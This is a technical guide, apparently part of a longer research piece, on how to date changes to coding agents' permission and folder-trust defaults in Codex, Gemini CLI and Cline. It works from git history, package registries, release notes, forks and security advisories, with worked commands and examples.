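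The committer date is usually the better choice for dating defaults, and *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data* (Flint, Chauhan and Dyer, 2022) recommends it for most research. It fails when a project uses merge commits, as in the example above, and when someone rebases repeatedly. Each rebase overwrites the previous committer dates, so if the owner of a customised copy of an agent keeps it current by rebasing, the copy may show only the date of the latest update.

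GitHub also stores the opening and merging times of each pull request outside git, on its own clock. Its command-line client prints them:

```
gh api repos/openai/codex/pulls/4941 --jq '.created_at, .merged_at'
```

*The promises and perils of mining GitHub*, a 2014 study by Kalliamvakou and colleagues that Flint and colleagues cite, found that GitHub fails to mark many merged pull requests as merged. A maintainer may apply the change by hand and close the request, so a researcher who skips closed requests could miss the one that changed a default. Conversely, GitHub marks a request as merged if its commits reach the main branch another way, such as through a second pull request.

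### Why pull-request numbers don't give the order

Pull requests are numbered in the order they are opened, so Codex's #4941, which repaired the trust question, could join the main branch after #5568. The commit for #5568 is dated 28 October 2025 at 01:19 UTC. The patch for #4941, *Handle "Don't Trust" directory selection in onboarding* (da Motta, 2025), is dated 14 November, almost 18 days later.

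#4941 has a lower number than #5568, so da Motta opened it first, and the work had begun by 28 October at the latest. The merged commit's dates don't show this, as one would expect after a squash. Someone studying how long the repair took would also need the pull request's opening date.

Time zones can also reverse the apparent order of commits. In the copy of Codex's history in *Commit graph*, #5796 is dated 18:57 on 26 October 2025, seven hours behind UTC, and #5797 is dated 01:55 UTC on 27 October. #5796 seems to come first by both number and calendar date, but its time in UTC is 01:57 on 27 October, two and a half minutes after #5797. Even a date given only to the day needs a time zone, because #5568 is dated 28 October in UTC, when it was still early evening on 27 October in California.

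The safest test of order uses no clock. Each commit names its parent, so git can check whether one commit is among the ancestors of another:

```
git merge-base --is-ancestor 66a4b89822 89ecc00b79 && echo '#5568 came first'
```

*Library Adoption Dynamics in Software Teams* (2020) uses these parent links instead of timestamps to order its data. It also describes how a program can return to an earlier state, a complication that applies to defaults. Suppose a developer commits some code on Monday, changes it on Wednesday and restores Monday's version on Friday. The order of the commits is clear, but `git blame` dates the restored lines to Friday. If those lines set a default, researchers have to read the commits before Friday to learn that users had the same default earlier in the week.

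Ancestry can also help date a commit whose date looks wrong. If the commit lies on the main branch between two commits that GitHub's server made, it must have joined the branch between the times when those two were made.

### How often the dates are wrong

Many of the warnings about git dates go back to *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git* (2009). In it, Bird, Rigby and colleagues pointed out that a repository's owner can reorder, combine or delete commits before publishing them, and that a commit's identifier doesn't show when someone made it. They didn't measure how many dates were wrong.

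Flint and colleagues looked for suspicious dates in about 54 million commits from four collections. Three held Git projects in Java, Kotlin and Python from GitHub, and the fourth held older Subversion projects from SourceForge. They searched for dates before 19 November 1990, when the version-control system CVS came out, dates later than the collection, and commits dated earlier than their parents.

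| Collection | Commits | Dated before CVS | Older than a parent | Dated in the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java (Git) | 23.2 million | 3,612 | 13,599 | 11 |
| Kotlin (Git) | 11.0 million | 6 | 2,635 | 0 |
| Python (Git) | 5.4 million | 20 | 12,275 | 4 |
| SourceForge (Subversion) | 15.1 million | 46,266 | 65,238 | 75 |

In the three Git collections combined, about seven commits in 10,000 were dated earlier than a parent commit. Impossible dates were even rarer. This fits *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects* (2014), which found impossible dates, some in the 22nd century, in fewer than one commit in a thousand.

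These rates are minimums. Flint and colleagues left out merge commits because checking them produced many false alarms. More importantly, their test can only find a date that contradicts another date. If a laptop's clock is two hours slow and the previous commit was a day earlier, the wrong date looks normal. *Constructing Temporal Networks of OSS Programming Language Ecosystems* (2023) would also miss this error, because it removes commits dated after its data was collected but doesn't check for other wrong dates.

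Many of the errors came from software that converts or synchronises repositories. Of the very old Git commits that Flint and colleagues could look up on GitHub, 90 per cent contained a tag from `git-svn`, which links Git to Subversion. Twenty repositories accounted for 59 per cent of the bad commits. Popular projects could also be affected, such as the Python project Scrapy, which had over 41,000 stars on GitHub and 17 bad commits.

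A date in 1970 does little harm when someone is dating a single default, because anyone reading the commit will notice it. Such dates matter when a program computes averages over thousands of commits that nobody reads. Small errors cause more trouble when a default has to be dated to the day. Among commits dated earlier than a parent commit, the median gap was under three hours in Kotlin, about eight in Java and about eleven in Python. Flint and colleagues suspect that wrong time zones caused many of these gaps. If commits are spread evenly over the day, an eight-hour error changes the calendar date about one time in three.

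In one case they examined, a commit made on GitHub was timestamped 5:56 pm, while its parent, apparently made on the developer's own machine, was timestamped 6:39 pm. They found 864 out-of-order commits with GitHub's "Verified" label, which suggests that this mismatch between clocks is fairly common.

Codex is less exposed to that problem. Its main-branch commit titles usually end in a pull-request number, as GitHub's squash commits do, so most of the dates probably come from GitHub's server. A researcher can check the few dates that matter by looking at each commit's committer and signature. After that, the most likely mistakes are using the wrong kind of date and forgetting the time zone.

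The choice of date also affects monthly counts of changes and comparisons between agents. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Tool Matter?*, ran two mining programs on ten large projects and found that even counts of commits and developers could differ by up to 500 per cent. In one period of the Spark project, one program found 1,593 commits and the other 331. To bring the results closer, they had to make many adjustments, including making both programs divide time by committer date. They don't say how much of the difference was due to dates.

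Out-of-order commit dates can also make a search for a single default incomplete. `git log --since` normally stops when it reaches a commit older than the given date, so one commit from a machine whose clock was behind can make it miss newer-dated commits further back in the history. The option `--since-as-filter` makes git check the whole history.

### What the history leaves out

A public repository can't show how old its first contents were. If a default is present in the first public commit, the developers may have chosen it the same day or a year earlier. Codex's public history starts on 16 April 2025, so it gives only a latest possible date for anything in that first commit.

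The same problem arises later in a history when developers import a finished component all at once. `git blame` then gives the import date for every line of the component. Some import tools try to preserve the original dates, but they don't always succeed. Flint and colleagues found a project moved from CodePlex, Microsoft's old hosting site, in which eight commits were dated within four seconds of each other on 2 January 1970.

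Companies may also develop software privately and copy it out at intervals. Google made a tool for this called MOE (Make Open Easy), which synchronises an internal repository with a public one and can remove material in the process. Flint and colleagues found MOE-related messages 465 times among their bad commits. They suspect that the public repositories received internal patches after newer contributions from outsiders. Even when the dates are in order, such a history may record only the exported versions, so a default changed on Monday and changed back on Wednesday could leave no trace in a copy made on Friday.

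Public development loses material as well. A developer can replace a branch on the server with a rewritten version (a force push) or delete it after reviewers reject the work. Bird and colleagues therefore warn that the surviving commits may be only the successful ones. This loss matters more for explaining a default than for establishing which one users had, because a rejected proposal can show what the developers considered and when.

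Other people's copies of a repository sometimes preserve this lost work. An outside mirror of Codex, shown in OpenAI's *Compare commits* (2025), has a commit by Michael Bolin from 14 December 2025 about the list of commands that Codex treats as safe. The commits listed below it have pull-request numbers in their titles, but this one doesn't, so it probably comes from a working branch before squashing. If so, its date shows when the work was done, which a squash would have replaced with the merge time.

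### Outside records with their own clocks

Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, visits repositories and stores their files, commits and branches. It records the time of each visit by its own clock. A commit in the archive's copy from 1 June therefore existed by that day, whatever date the commit itself has. A later copy may show that a branch has since moved or disappeared. The archive can't hold a commit that appeared and vanished between two visits.

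Flint and colleagues had to rely on this archive because 917 of the 7,569 projects in which they had found bad dates, about 12 per cent, were missing from GitHub. Software Heritage had all 917 projects but not every commit, partly because it and the collections under study had copied the projects at different times. The researchers dropped 1,154 of 38,624 commits, about 3 per cent, because they couldn't confirm them from either GitHub or the archive.

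GH Archive has recorded events on public GitHub repositories, such as pushes and merges, since 2011. GitHub records the times, so a contributor's clock can't affect them. The log can also be used to find commits that a force push has removed from a branch. Each push event identifies the commit that was then at the tip of the branch, and you can often still get an abandoned commit from GitHub by its full hash.

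Andreina and colleagues used these two facts to build a tool called GitWatch, which they used to trace 47 Bitcoin patches through five other cryptocurrencies. They checked it against five cases in which release notes gave the true delay. For one Litecoin patch, the method based on event times gave a delay of 529 days, but the true delay was 28. They attribute such errors to events missing from the archive. For a Dogecoin change, the same method gave 147 days, while the release notes gave 958. That difference may be partly due to a real delay between commit and release, since code can sit in a repository long before its developers release it. An event in GH Archive is therefore good evidence that something had happened by a certain time, but a missing event is only weak evidence that it had not.

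Abandoned forks are also useful records. A fork is a copy of a repository under another account, and many owners never update theirs. One fork of Codex preserves OpenAI's early README, where a section headed "Security Model & Permissions" explains the `--approval-mode` flag. In another fork, the heading is "Security model & permissions". The two forks must come from different moments in the project's history. Comparing forks would reveal a change in a default in the same way.

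To use a fork as a witness, fetch it into a copy of the original repository and find the newest commit that the two share:

```
git remote add witness ADDRESS-OF-FORK
git fetch witness
git show -s --format=fuller "$(git merge-base origin/main witness/main)"
```

GitHub records when the owner created the fork. If the owner never updated it, the shared commit was the latest one on the main branch at that time, so its default was still current. A second such fork with the new default gives the other end of the interval in which the default changed, and both times come from GitHub's server. If the shared commit is newer than the fork, the owner has updated the fork since creating it, so the creation time no longer dates its contents.

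## From a merged change to the version people run, with Gemini CLI as the example

Git can also help find the first version that contains a change, because developers usually mark each version with a tag, a name such as `v0.39.0` attached to one commit. List the tags whose history includes the commit, oldest first:

```
git fetch --tags
git tag --contains COMMIT --sort=creatordate | head -3
```

For Codex's change of 7 August 2025, `COMMIT` would be `bc28b87c7b`. The method works if a project builds its releases from the main branch. Google builds many versions of Gemini CLI another way, and for those versions the command gives too late a date.

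### Fixes copied into older versions

Google releases ordinary changes to Gemini CLI weekly, but it copies urgent fixes into versions that are already out. Google's *Gemini CLI releases* describes the procedure. When a maintainer comments `/patch` on a merged pull request, a workflow creates a branch from the latest release, cherry-picks the commit onto it and opens a second pull request. Once a maintainer merges the second pull request, another workflow publishes a patch version.

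The copy has its own identifier, so git doesn't treat it as the same commit. In April 2026, Google changed which file paths the agent may write to in Plan Mode, where it drafts a plan before editing any code. The commit on the main branch was `a4e98c0`, from pull request #25138. Google's *fix(patch): cherry-pick a4e98c0* (2026) records that a maintainer merged a copy into the release branch as `8d4bd62` on 21 April, to make version 0.39.0-preview.1. Version 0.39.0 followed on 23 April and included the copy, but `git tag --contains a4e98c0` doesn't list 0.39.0. The release notes, as reproduced by the outside tracker changelogs.info, also list #25138 as new in 0.40.0, from 28 April, rather than 0.39.0.

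The solution is to compare the patches themselves. `git patch-id` calculates a fingerprint from the changed lines and the lines around them, and ignores the author, the dates, the line numbers and the spacing:

```
git show a4e98c0 | git patch-id --stable
git show 8d4bd62 | git patch-id --stable
```

If the first value in both results is the same, the two commits make the same change. When the copy's identifier is unknown, `git cherry` looks for it:

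```
git cherry v0.39.0 a4e98c0 a4e98c0^
```

A minus sign before the result means that 0.39.0 contains an equivalent patch, and a plus sign means that git found none. The change may still be present despite a plus sign, because developers sometimes have to alter a patch to fit older code, which gives it a new fingerprint. Google's workflow marks copies that don't fit cleanly with `[CONFLICTS]`. Two of the six patches listed for 0.23.0 in Google's *Gemini CLI changelog* have that mark. Checking such patches requires searching the tag for the changed line with `git grep`.

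### Nightly, preview and stable

Google releases Gemini CLI through nightly, preview and stable channels. Each night, it publishes the main branch as a nightly version. Every Tuesday at about 20:00 UTC, it promotes the latest nightly to preview and the previous week's preview to stable. An ordinary change therefore reaches most users one to two weeks after it is merged.

The recorded dates don't always follow this plan. According to Google's *Gemini CLI release notes*, 0.39.0 came out on a Thursday and 0.43.0 on a Friday. Version numbers are also a poor guide to release order. On 23 April 2026 Google published both the stable 0.39.0 and a nightly numbered 0.41.0, and a nightly numbered 0.36.0 appeared six days after the stable 0.36.0.

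Nightly builds are the best way to narrow down the date of a change, because their names contain the day and the commit. For example, `0.41.0-nightly.20260427.g42587de73` was built on 27 April from commit `42587de73` (the `g` is a prefix). If Google published nightlies before and after a merge, a researcher can install both and compare them.

### Dates from package registries

Google distributes Gemini CLI through the npm registry, which records by its own clock when it received each version. Neither a developer's laptop nor GitHub has any part in that date:

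```
npm view @google/gemini-cli time --json
npm view @google/gemini-cli dist-tags
```

The first command prints a publication time for every version. The second shows which versions currently have the labels `latest`, `preview` and `nightly`. Google's release workflow uses npm to determine the current versions, and stops if a matching git tag or GitHub release is missing. Maintainers can publish to npm and skip the GitHub release, so a list taken from GitHub may omit some versions.

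PyPI records an upload time for each file. A version can have several files, and a project may add one later, so the earliest upload time is the one to use. The marketplaces for editor extensions also date each version, but the same version may appear in two marketplaces on different days.

A version's publication time is the earliest date users could have had its new defaults. Someone who installs Gemini CLI without naming a version gets the one labelled `latest`, and the registry shows only which version has that label now. Google's preferred way to undo a bad release is to move the label back to an older version, which could revert the defaults for new installations without any new version or commit. The run history of Google's release workflows and old copies of the package's npm page may show such a move. For example, Google's *Gemini CLI*, a copy of that page from July 2025, lists 0.1.9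 as the current version.

Third-party release lists can fill gaps but are also incomplete. changelogs.info omits 0.39.1 and 0.40.0-preview.3, the two most important versions in the history of Gemini CLI's headless default. On 17 May 2026, the package index ecosyste.ms still listed 0.1.21 as the newest version of Google's GitHub Action, more than three weeks after 0.1.22 was released. Linux distributions date their packages independently. An entry from 22 December 2025 in openSUSE's *File gemini-cli.changes of Package gemini-cli* covers 0.21.1, 0.21.2 and 0.21.3, so all three existed by that morning.

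Google's announcement dates also need checking against npm. Its release notes date 0.4.0 to 1 September 2025. But NewReleases' *github google-gemini/gemini-cli v0.1.19*, a tracker page saved around 6 September, lists 0.4.0-preview.1 and 0.3.2 among the latest releases and doesn't mention a finished 0.4.0. So 1 September is probably the preview's release date.

### Withdrawn versions, automatic updates and pins

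Developers sometimes withdraw a version. On npm they can deprecate it, which leaves it available with a warning, or remove it, which is subject to stricter conditions after the first 72 hours. npm never lets anyone reuse a removed version's number, and its publication time normally stays in the `time` list. A version that appears there but not in the output of `npm view @google/gemini-cli versions` was therefore removed. PyPI lets developers "yank" a version, after which installers skip it unless the user asks for that exact number. People who installed a version before it was withdrawn may still have it, along with its defaults.

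Google added automatic updates to Gemini CLI in #4686, in summer 2025. NewReleases' *npm @google/gemini-cli 0.1.21* lists the change under 0.1.21, but that list goes back many versions and includes the release entries for 0.1.13, 0.1.15, 0.1.16 and 0.1.17. The change appears between the entries for 0.1.13 and 0.1.15, so users probably had automatic updates by 0.1.15, several versions before 0.1.21.

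An automatic update may also have changed a user's channel. A nightly from 29 April 2026 includes a fix, #26132, that prevents updates from moving users to a less stable channel. Before that fix, someone who had installed the stable version could apparently end up with preview defaults.

Users and projects can also pin an agent by naming an exact version. The old default then applies until someone changes the version number. If the pin is in a file tracked by git, the file's history shows when the pin changed.

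### Reading and running an old version

It is often unnecessary to run an old version at all. `npm pack` downloads the published files without installing them, and a search then shows whether they contain a setting:

```
npm pack @google/gemini-cli@0.29.0
mkdir old && tar -xzf google-gemini-cli-0.29.0.tgz -C old
grep -rn 'defaultApprovalMode' old
```

Google splits the program into two packages, so a setting that isn't in this one may be in `@google/gemini-cli-core`. `npm diff` compares two published versions directly:

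```
npm diff --diff=@google/gemini-cli-core@0.39.0 --diff=@google/gemini-cli-core@0.39.1
```

This is most useful for patch releases, which contain few changes. It is much less useful when a build tool has combined the code into large files. In the build report for Google's April patch, a 14.9-megabyte file disappeared and another of the same size appeared under a new name, although the patch was small. Setting names usually stay the same in the combined files, so a text search for them still works.

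To see what a version does, run it in a container that has no access to the researcher's home folder. The settings are then empty, and the agent can't reach any real files or passwords. The script below checks which versions have the `--approval-mode` flag, and needs no account because it only prints the help text:

```
docker run --rm -i node:20 bash -s <<'EOF'
for v in 0.1.9 0.1.19 0.3.2 0.21.3 0.24.0; do
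  help=$(npx -y "@google/gemini-cli@$v" --help </dev/null 2>&1)
  case $help in
    *--approval-mode*) echo "$v has the flag" ;;
    *--yolo*)          echo "$v lacks the flag" ;;
    *)                 echo "$v did not run" ;;
  esac
done
EOF
```

The older flag `--yolo` is a control for detecting failed installations. When two neighbouring versions in the list produce different results, the next run can test the versions between them.

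Observing the permissions themselves takes more work, because the agent has to contact a model. Several things can stop an old version at that point:

- **Accounts.** Google replaced Gemini CLI with another program, Antigravity CLI, for unpaid and Google One users on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Latest stable release* (2026). A researcher may need a paid account or an API key.
- **Models.** The old version may request a model that Google no longer offers.
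- **Surrounding software.** Version 0.1.9 required Node.js 18 or later, and an old program may fail on a much newer Node.js. npm may also install newer copies of the libraries the program depends on. Adding `--before=2026-04-24` to `npm install` limits npm to packages that existed by that date.
- **Automatic updates.** The program may replace itself with the current version unless the researcher turns updates off.

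An old version can also run without errors but behave differently than it once did. The changes listed for 0.24.0-preview.0 include settings that administrators control remotely (#15935), and a later nightly build fetches "experiments" from a server at startup. An old version that does this gets the server's current responses, so running it may not reproduce the permissions that users had at the time.

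### Gemini CLI's approval modes

Mullen and Salva (2025) announced the program in *Gemini CLI* on 25 June 2025. Google's *Core concepts* describes three approval modes. In the default mode, the agent asks before any action that could have a significant effect, such as writing a file or running a command. In auto-edit mode, it changes files without asking but still asks before running commands. In YOLO mode ("you only look once"), it doesn't ask before any action. Google added a fourth, read-only mode called `plan` in 2026.

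YOLO mode is older than the flag `--approval-mode`. The notes for 0.1.19 already include a fix that concerns it, while the flag is missing from them. NewReleases dated that version "24 days ago" on a page whose newest entry was a nightly of 6 September 2025, which puts it at about 13 August. The latest possible date for the flag is 15 January 2026, when Google (2026) merged plan mode and described starting it with `--approval-mode=plan`. The container script above should narrow those five months to one version. The history of the file that reads the flags will then give the commit:

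```
git log --reverse --oneline -S'approval-mode' origin/main -- packages/cli/src/config/config.ts
```

The setting `general.defaultApprovalMode` lets users save their choice of starting mode. It isn't in the list of changes for 0.24.0-preview.0, from early January 2026, but it appears in a copy of Google's settings page inside a published package of a Gemini CLI fork. The newest preview notes in that package, Google's *Preview release* (2026), are for 0.29.0-preview.0 and are dated 10 February. The setting therefore probably arrived between those two previews. The earlier limit is less certain because release notes can omit a new setting, but running `npm pack` on the few versions in between would settle it.

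| Date | Version | Change | Effect for a user who had set nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2025 | First public release | Launch | Starting point: the agent asks |
| 13 August 2025 to 15 January 2026 | After 0.1.19 | `--approval-mode` flag | None: new option |
| 14 January 2026 | 0.24.0 | Folders untrusted by default (#15943) | New folders start with restrictions |
| Early January to 10 February 2026 | 0.24.0-preview.0 to 0.29.0-preview.0 | `general.defaultApprovalMode` setting | None: new option |
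| 17 February 2026 | 0.29.0 | Plan Mode announced | None: new option |
| 17 March 2026 | 0.34.0 | Plan Mode "enabled by default" | Mode available, but sessions still start in `default` |

The phrase "enabled by default" in the March entry is easy to misread. It meant that users no longer had to turn on an experimental setting to use plan mode, not that sessions began in that mode. Google's settings page still describes `default` as the mode that prompts for approval. The announcement for 0.44.0, from 27 May 2026, describes a "Unified Auto Mode" without making clear whether "auto" refers to approvals or to the choice of model, so a researcher has to read the pull request (#26714).

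Google introduced folder trust as an option in August 2025 (#5798). The notes for 0.1.19 list the change, but they place it before the entry for the 0.1.18 release, so it probably shipped in 0.1.18. Google made "untrusted" the default in January 2026, but headless runs remained an exception for another three months.

### April 2026: headless runs stop trusting the folder

Until April 2026, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the current folder whenever it ran headless, so it loaded the project's settings and environment variables without anyone's approval. Google then made headless runs require a person to mark the folder as trusted first, as interactive runs already did. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in a public database of security advisories, describes both defaults.

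The same release changed how `--yolo` works. In that mode, Gemini CLI had ignored a user's detailed list of permitted tools, but from 0.39.1 it applied the list. This affected only people who had chosen both the flag and such a list, so it didn't change a default.

The pull request for the trust change is #25814. It reached users on several dates:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Headless default | Is #25814 in the release notes? |
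|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 0.39.0, 0.40.0-preview.2 and a 0.41.0 nightly | Folder trusted | No |
| 23 or 24 April | 0.39.1 (stable) | Folder must be marked trusted | No entry in Google's announcements |
| By 24 April | 0.40.0-preview.3 | Folder must be marked trusted | Not in the tracker's list |
| 27 April | 0.41.0 nightly | Folder must be marked trusted | Yes |
| 28 April | 0.40.0 (stable) | Folder must be marked trusted | No |
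| 28 April | 0.41.0-preview.0 | Folder must be marked trusted | Yes |
| 5 May | 0.41.0 (stable) | Folder must be marked trusted | Yes, as new |

Version 0.39.0 came out on 23 April, and the advisory that names 0.39.1 as the fix appeared at 19:30 UTC on 24 April, so 0.39.1 was released between the two. npm's publication time would date the release to the minute.

Someone who relied on release notes would choose 5 May, since #25814 appears as a new change in NewReleases' *npm @google/gemini-cli 0.41.0*. The blog VibecodedThis did so, and described versions before 0.41.0 as having the old behaviour. That is wrong for 0.39.1 and 0.40.0. Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance* also gives 0.39.1 as the version that introduced the new controls. The method for cherry-picked fixes can confirm this from the code:

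```
C=$(git log --format=%H --grep='(#25814)$' origin/main)
git tag --contains "$C" --sort=creatordate | head -1
for t in v0.39.0 v0.39.1 v0.40.0-preview.2 v0.40.0-preview.3 v0.40.0; do
  echo "$t $(git cherry "$t" "$C" "$C^")"
done
```

The second line should print a nightly from late April. The loop should print a plus sign for 0.39.0 and 0.40.0-preview.2 and a minus sign for the other three, unless Google had to alter the patch to fit.

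Many headless runs happen on GitHub, where a project can store a workflow, a file of steps that GitHub's servers carry out automatically. Google provides a ready-made step, the GitHub Action `run-gemini-cli`, whose first version dates from 4 August 2025. Google released version 0.1.22 on 24 April 2026, and its notes in DevOps Actions' *Run Gemini CLI* (2026) include new guidance on trust.

Such a workflow has separate version settings for the Action and Gemini CLI. By default, the Action installs the latest Gemini CLI each time it runs. A workflow that didn't pin the CLI version therefore got the new default on its first run after 0.39.1 became `latest`, even if it pinned the Action. A workflow that set `gemini_cli_version` to 0.39.0 kept the old default unless its owner changed that setting.

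So two projects could have had different defaults on 25 April even though neither project's git history showed a change that week. The log of a run may show which version it used, but GitHub deletes these logs after 90 days unless the project sets a different retention period.

A later edit to a workflow file can show when a project responded to the change. Workflows that depended on automatic trust no longer loaded the project's settings until someone set an environment variable declaring the folder trusted. Google set `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE: 'true'` in one of its own workflows. That workflow is also unpinned, because it refers to the Action as `@v0`, a tag that Google can move to newer versions. In Google's trust guidance, the variable is `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`, so searching workflow files for `TRUST_WORKSPACE`, which appears in both names, is safest.

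The rule for headless runs has continued to change. On 8 September 2026, Google announced "fail-closed" workspace trust in version 0.59.0. "Fail-closed" normally means that the program refuses trust when it can't establish it. Version 0.64.0, from 13 October, includes a fix to how headless runs receive the trust decision (#29528). The titles of these changes don't show whether either one changed the result for someone who hadn't set anything, so both need the kind of test described above.

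### Security advisories as dated sources

The advisory is the clearest single record of the April change because it gives the old default, the new default and the exact versions before and after the change. Developers rarely write all of this down in one place, but an advisory has to include enough detail for users to tell whether they are affected. Its publication time is also recorded outside the project's repository.

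OSV lists every version of the npm package before 0.39.1 as affected. It lists 0.40.0-preview.2 separately because that preview has a higher number than 0.39.1 but still had the old default. The Hacker News shortened this to "before 0.39.1" and "before 0.40.0-preview.3". Taken literally, the second phrase would include 0.39.1, which had the fix.

Even OSV's ranges miss some versions. The nightly of 23 April is numbered 0.41.0, above both ranges, so a program that checks version numbers would treat it as fixed. But #25814 was made after that nightly, so the nightly still had the old default. The ranges fit the stable and preview channels but are unreliable for nightlies.

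An advisory is better evidence for when a default ended than for when it began. OSV marks the starting version as unknown and treats all versions before the fix as affected. But folder trust didn't exist before August 2025, so the earliest versions had no trust decision for a headless run to skip. Finding the start of the old default still requires the git history.

Databases also copy advisories from one another and may drop details. GitLab's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) has the same npm ranges as OSV but none for the GitHub Action, which OSV lists as affected in versions before 0.1.22. When The Hacker News reported the flaw, it had no CVE number, the identifier that many security databases use, so a search by CVE would have missed it. OSV's entry changed on 5 May 2026, but it comes from GitHub's advisory database, a public git repository, so a researcher can check whether the ranges were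 the same on 24 April.

The larger problem is that a history built from advisories would consist almost entirely of defaults becoming stricter. This advisory exists because researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security reported the old default to Google's reward programme. Developers don't normally publish an advisory when they relax a default on purpose, which OpenAI did with Codex in August 2025.

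## Defaults that differ by user and by product, with Cline and OpenHands as examples

The release date of a new default doesn't show who got it. Existing users often keep the settings saved on their machines, while new users get the new built-in values. A project's products may also start with different permissions. Cline began as an extension for the code editor VS Code and now also has a command-line program, a software development kit (SDK) for building other programs on top of it, and hosted cloud sessions. OpenHands has a web interface, a command-line program, headless runs and an SDK. A record of either project's default on a given date must therefore include the product and the group of users, just as a record for Codex must include the folder's trust status and one for Claude Code must include the subscription plan.

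### Cline's built-in values

The Cline extension lets users approve categories of actions in advance. Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode* lists reading files, editing files, running commands, using the browser and using MCP servers. The same page recommends "a good default setup" in which only reading is approved, but this is advice to users rather than the extension's built-in default.

The built-in values are in a constant called `DEFAULT_AUTO_APPROVAL_SETTINGS`. This loop prints it as it stood in several releases, wherever the file was at the time:

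```
for t in v3.0.0 v3.10.0 v3.12.0 v3.15.1 v3.15.2 v3.19.7; do
  echo "== $t"
  git grep -h -A 25 'const DEFAULT_AUTO_APPROVAL_SETTINGS' "$t" -- src
done
```

When a value differs between two releases, `git log -L` on the constant finds the commit that changed it. The code is necessary because Cline's changelog rarely mentions built-in values:

| Version | Change | Information about the built-in value |
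|---|---|---|
| 1.4.0 | Setting to allow read-only operations | Off by default |
| 3.0.0 | Separate choices for different tools | None |
| 3.2.0 | Approval of individual MCP tools | None |
| 3.10.0 | Option to approve all commands | None, though "use at your own risk!" suggests off |
| 3.12.0 | Options for files outside the workspace | None |
| 3.15.2 | "More sensible default controls" | Some controls changed |
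| 3.16.1 | Switch that turns all automatic approval on or off | None |

The entry for 3.15.2 doesn't identify the controls or indicate whether they became stricter. Comparing the two releases should settle both points:

```
git diff v3.15.1 v3.15.2 -- '*AutoApprovalSettings*'
git log -1 --format=%cs v3.15.2
```

The second command prints the date of the tagged commit, which the changelog lacks. Even without the repository, the models listed in the changelog give rough dates. Version 3.15.0 added Mistral Medium 3, which Mistral released on 7 May 2025, so 3.15.2 can't be much older than that. Nor can it be newer than 3.26.2, which a SourceForge mirror of Cline (2025) dates to 21 August.

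The mirror also has the installable package for 3.26.2, a `.vsix` file. This is an ordinary zip archive, so a researcher can read the values that users received without installing anything:

```
unzip -p cline-3.26.2.vsix extension/dist/extension.js |
  grep -o 'actions:{readFiles:[^}]*}'
```

Build tools usually shorten `true` to `!0` and `false` to `!1`, so `readFiles:!0` would mean that Cline reads files without asking.

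A value of `true` for commands is harder to interpret because Cline relies on the model, rather than a fixed list, to identify safe commands. The model marks each command with a `requires_approval` flag, and "Execute safe commands" covers those it classifies as safe. Another model may classify the same command differently, so the default model affects the default permission. According to Releasebot's *Cline Release Notes*, people who used Cline's own model service without choosing a model got Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 4.1.24, Gemini 4 Argon in 4.1.25, Claude Sonnet 5.5 again in 4.1.26 and the first free model on Cline's list in 4.1.27. Releasebot first detected these four versions between 13 October and 23 November 2026.

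### Files outside the workspace, and YOLO mode

The changelog describes the 3.12 controls as new options to approve reading and editing files outside the workspace (the folder open in the editor). Cline wrote in its announcement that users could now "disable" automatic access to those files. The changelog's wording suggests that Cline used to ask before accessing outside files, while the announcement's suggests that it didn't ask if the user had approved reading or editing in general.

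If the announcement is right, the update split one permission into two. A user who had approved reading everywhere would then have a saved value for reading but none for reading outside the workspace. Whether they kept the wider permission depends on how the program handles a missing value. This could be tested by running versions 3.11 and 3.12 with the same saved settings and having each try to read a file outside the workspace.

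Cline's YOLO mode approves everything, including the switch from planning to acting. It has no entry in the changelog up to version 3.19.7. An older Cline page describes it as a checkbox in the settings, built mainly for an "upcoming" command-line program. That program was still a prerelease in Cline's notes for version 3.26.2, dated 21 August 2025. YOLO mode therefore probably appeared between mid-2025 and February 2026, when Cline announced version 2.0 of the program. In the extension, it was off by default.

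Cline also redesigned its approval menu in version 3.35 (Plushcap, *October 2025 Summaries*, 2025), but that doesn't mean any default value changed.

### Why existing users keep old defaults

VS Code lets each extension save its settings and keeps them when the extension updates. Fast.io's *How to Configure Cline settings.json & Global State* reports that Cline keeps most of its configuration in the editor's internal database instead of the `settings.json` file that users edit. A project's git history therefore doesn't usually show what Cline was allowed to do on a developer's machine.

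When the program starts, it must combine the user's saved values with the built-in ones. The JavaScript below shows two common ways to do this. The old version of Cline asks before reading and editing. The new version allows reading and adds a setting for outside files. The existing user has changed only one setting, to allow edits.

```
const before = { read: false, edit: false };
const after  = { read: true, edit: false, outside: false };
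const saved  = { ...before, edit: true };

console.log(undefined ?? after);       // new user
console.log(saved ?? after);           // existing user, saved group used whole
console.log({ ...after, ...saved });   // existing user, gaps filled in
```

It prints:

```
{ read: true, edit: false, outside: false }
{ read: false, edit: true }
{ read: false, edit: true, outside: false }
```

The existing user still has to approve every read, although they never touched that setting. When they changed a different setting in the same group, the program saved the whole group, including the old default for reading. The new default would have reached this user only if the program had saved just the changed value. Some programs save all the built-in values the first time they start, so even people who have never opened the settings keep the old defaults.

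To see which method Cline uses, search for the places that read the constant:

```
git grep -n 'DEFAULT_AUTO_APPROVAL_SETTINGS' v3.15.2 -- src
```

A line that puts `||` or `??` before the constant uses the saved group whole. A line with `...` before it fills the gaps.

The difference between the groups can last indefinitely. If Cline loads the saved settings as a unit, someone who approved edits in the menu in April 2025 and changed nothing afterward would still have the April value for reading in December. A history of the built-in values describes this person's permissions only up to the day they first changed a setting.

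A test with two versions can confirm what the code suggests. VS Code can run with separate data folders, which keeps the researcher's own settings out of the result:

```
d=$(mktemp -d)
vs() { code --user-data-dir "$d/data" --extensions-dir "$d/ext" "$@"; }
vs --install-extension cline-3.15.1.vsix
vs --wait --new-window .    # allow edits in Cline's menu, then close the window
vs --install-extension cline-3.15.2.vsix --force
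vs --new-window .           # read the menu again
```

The test needs two more runs with fresh folders. One installs only 3.15.2 and shows what a new user gets. The other installs 3.15.1, opens Cline without changing anything and then updates, which shows whether Cline saves its defaults when it first starts. Automatic extension updates have to be off throughout.

### When an update rewrites saved settings

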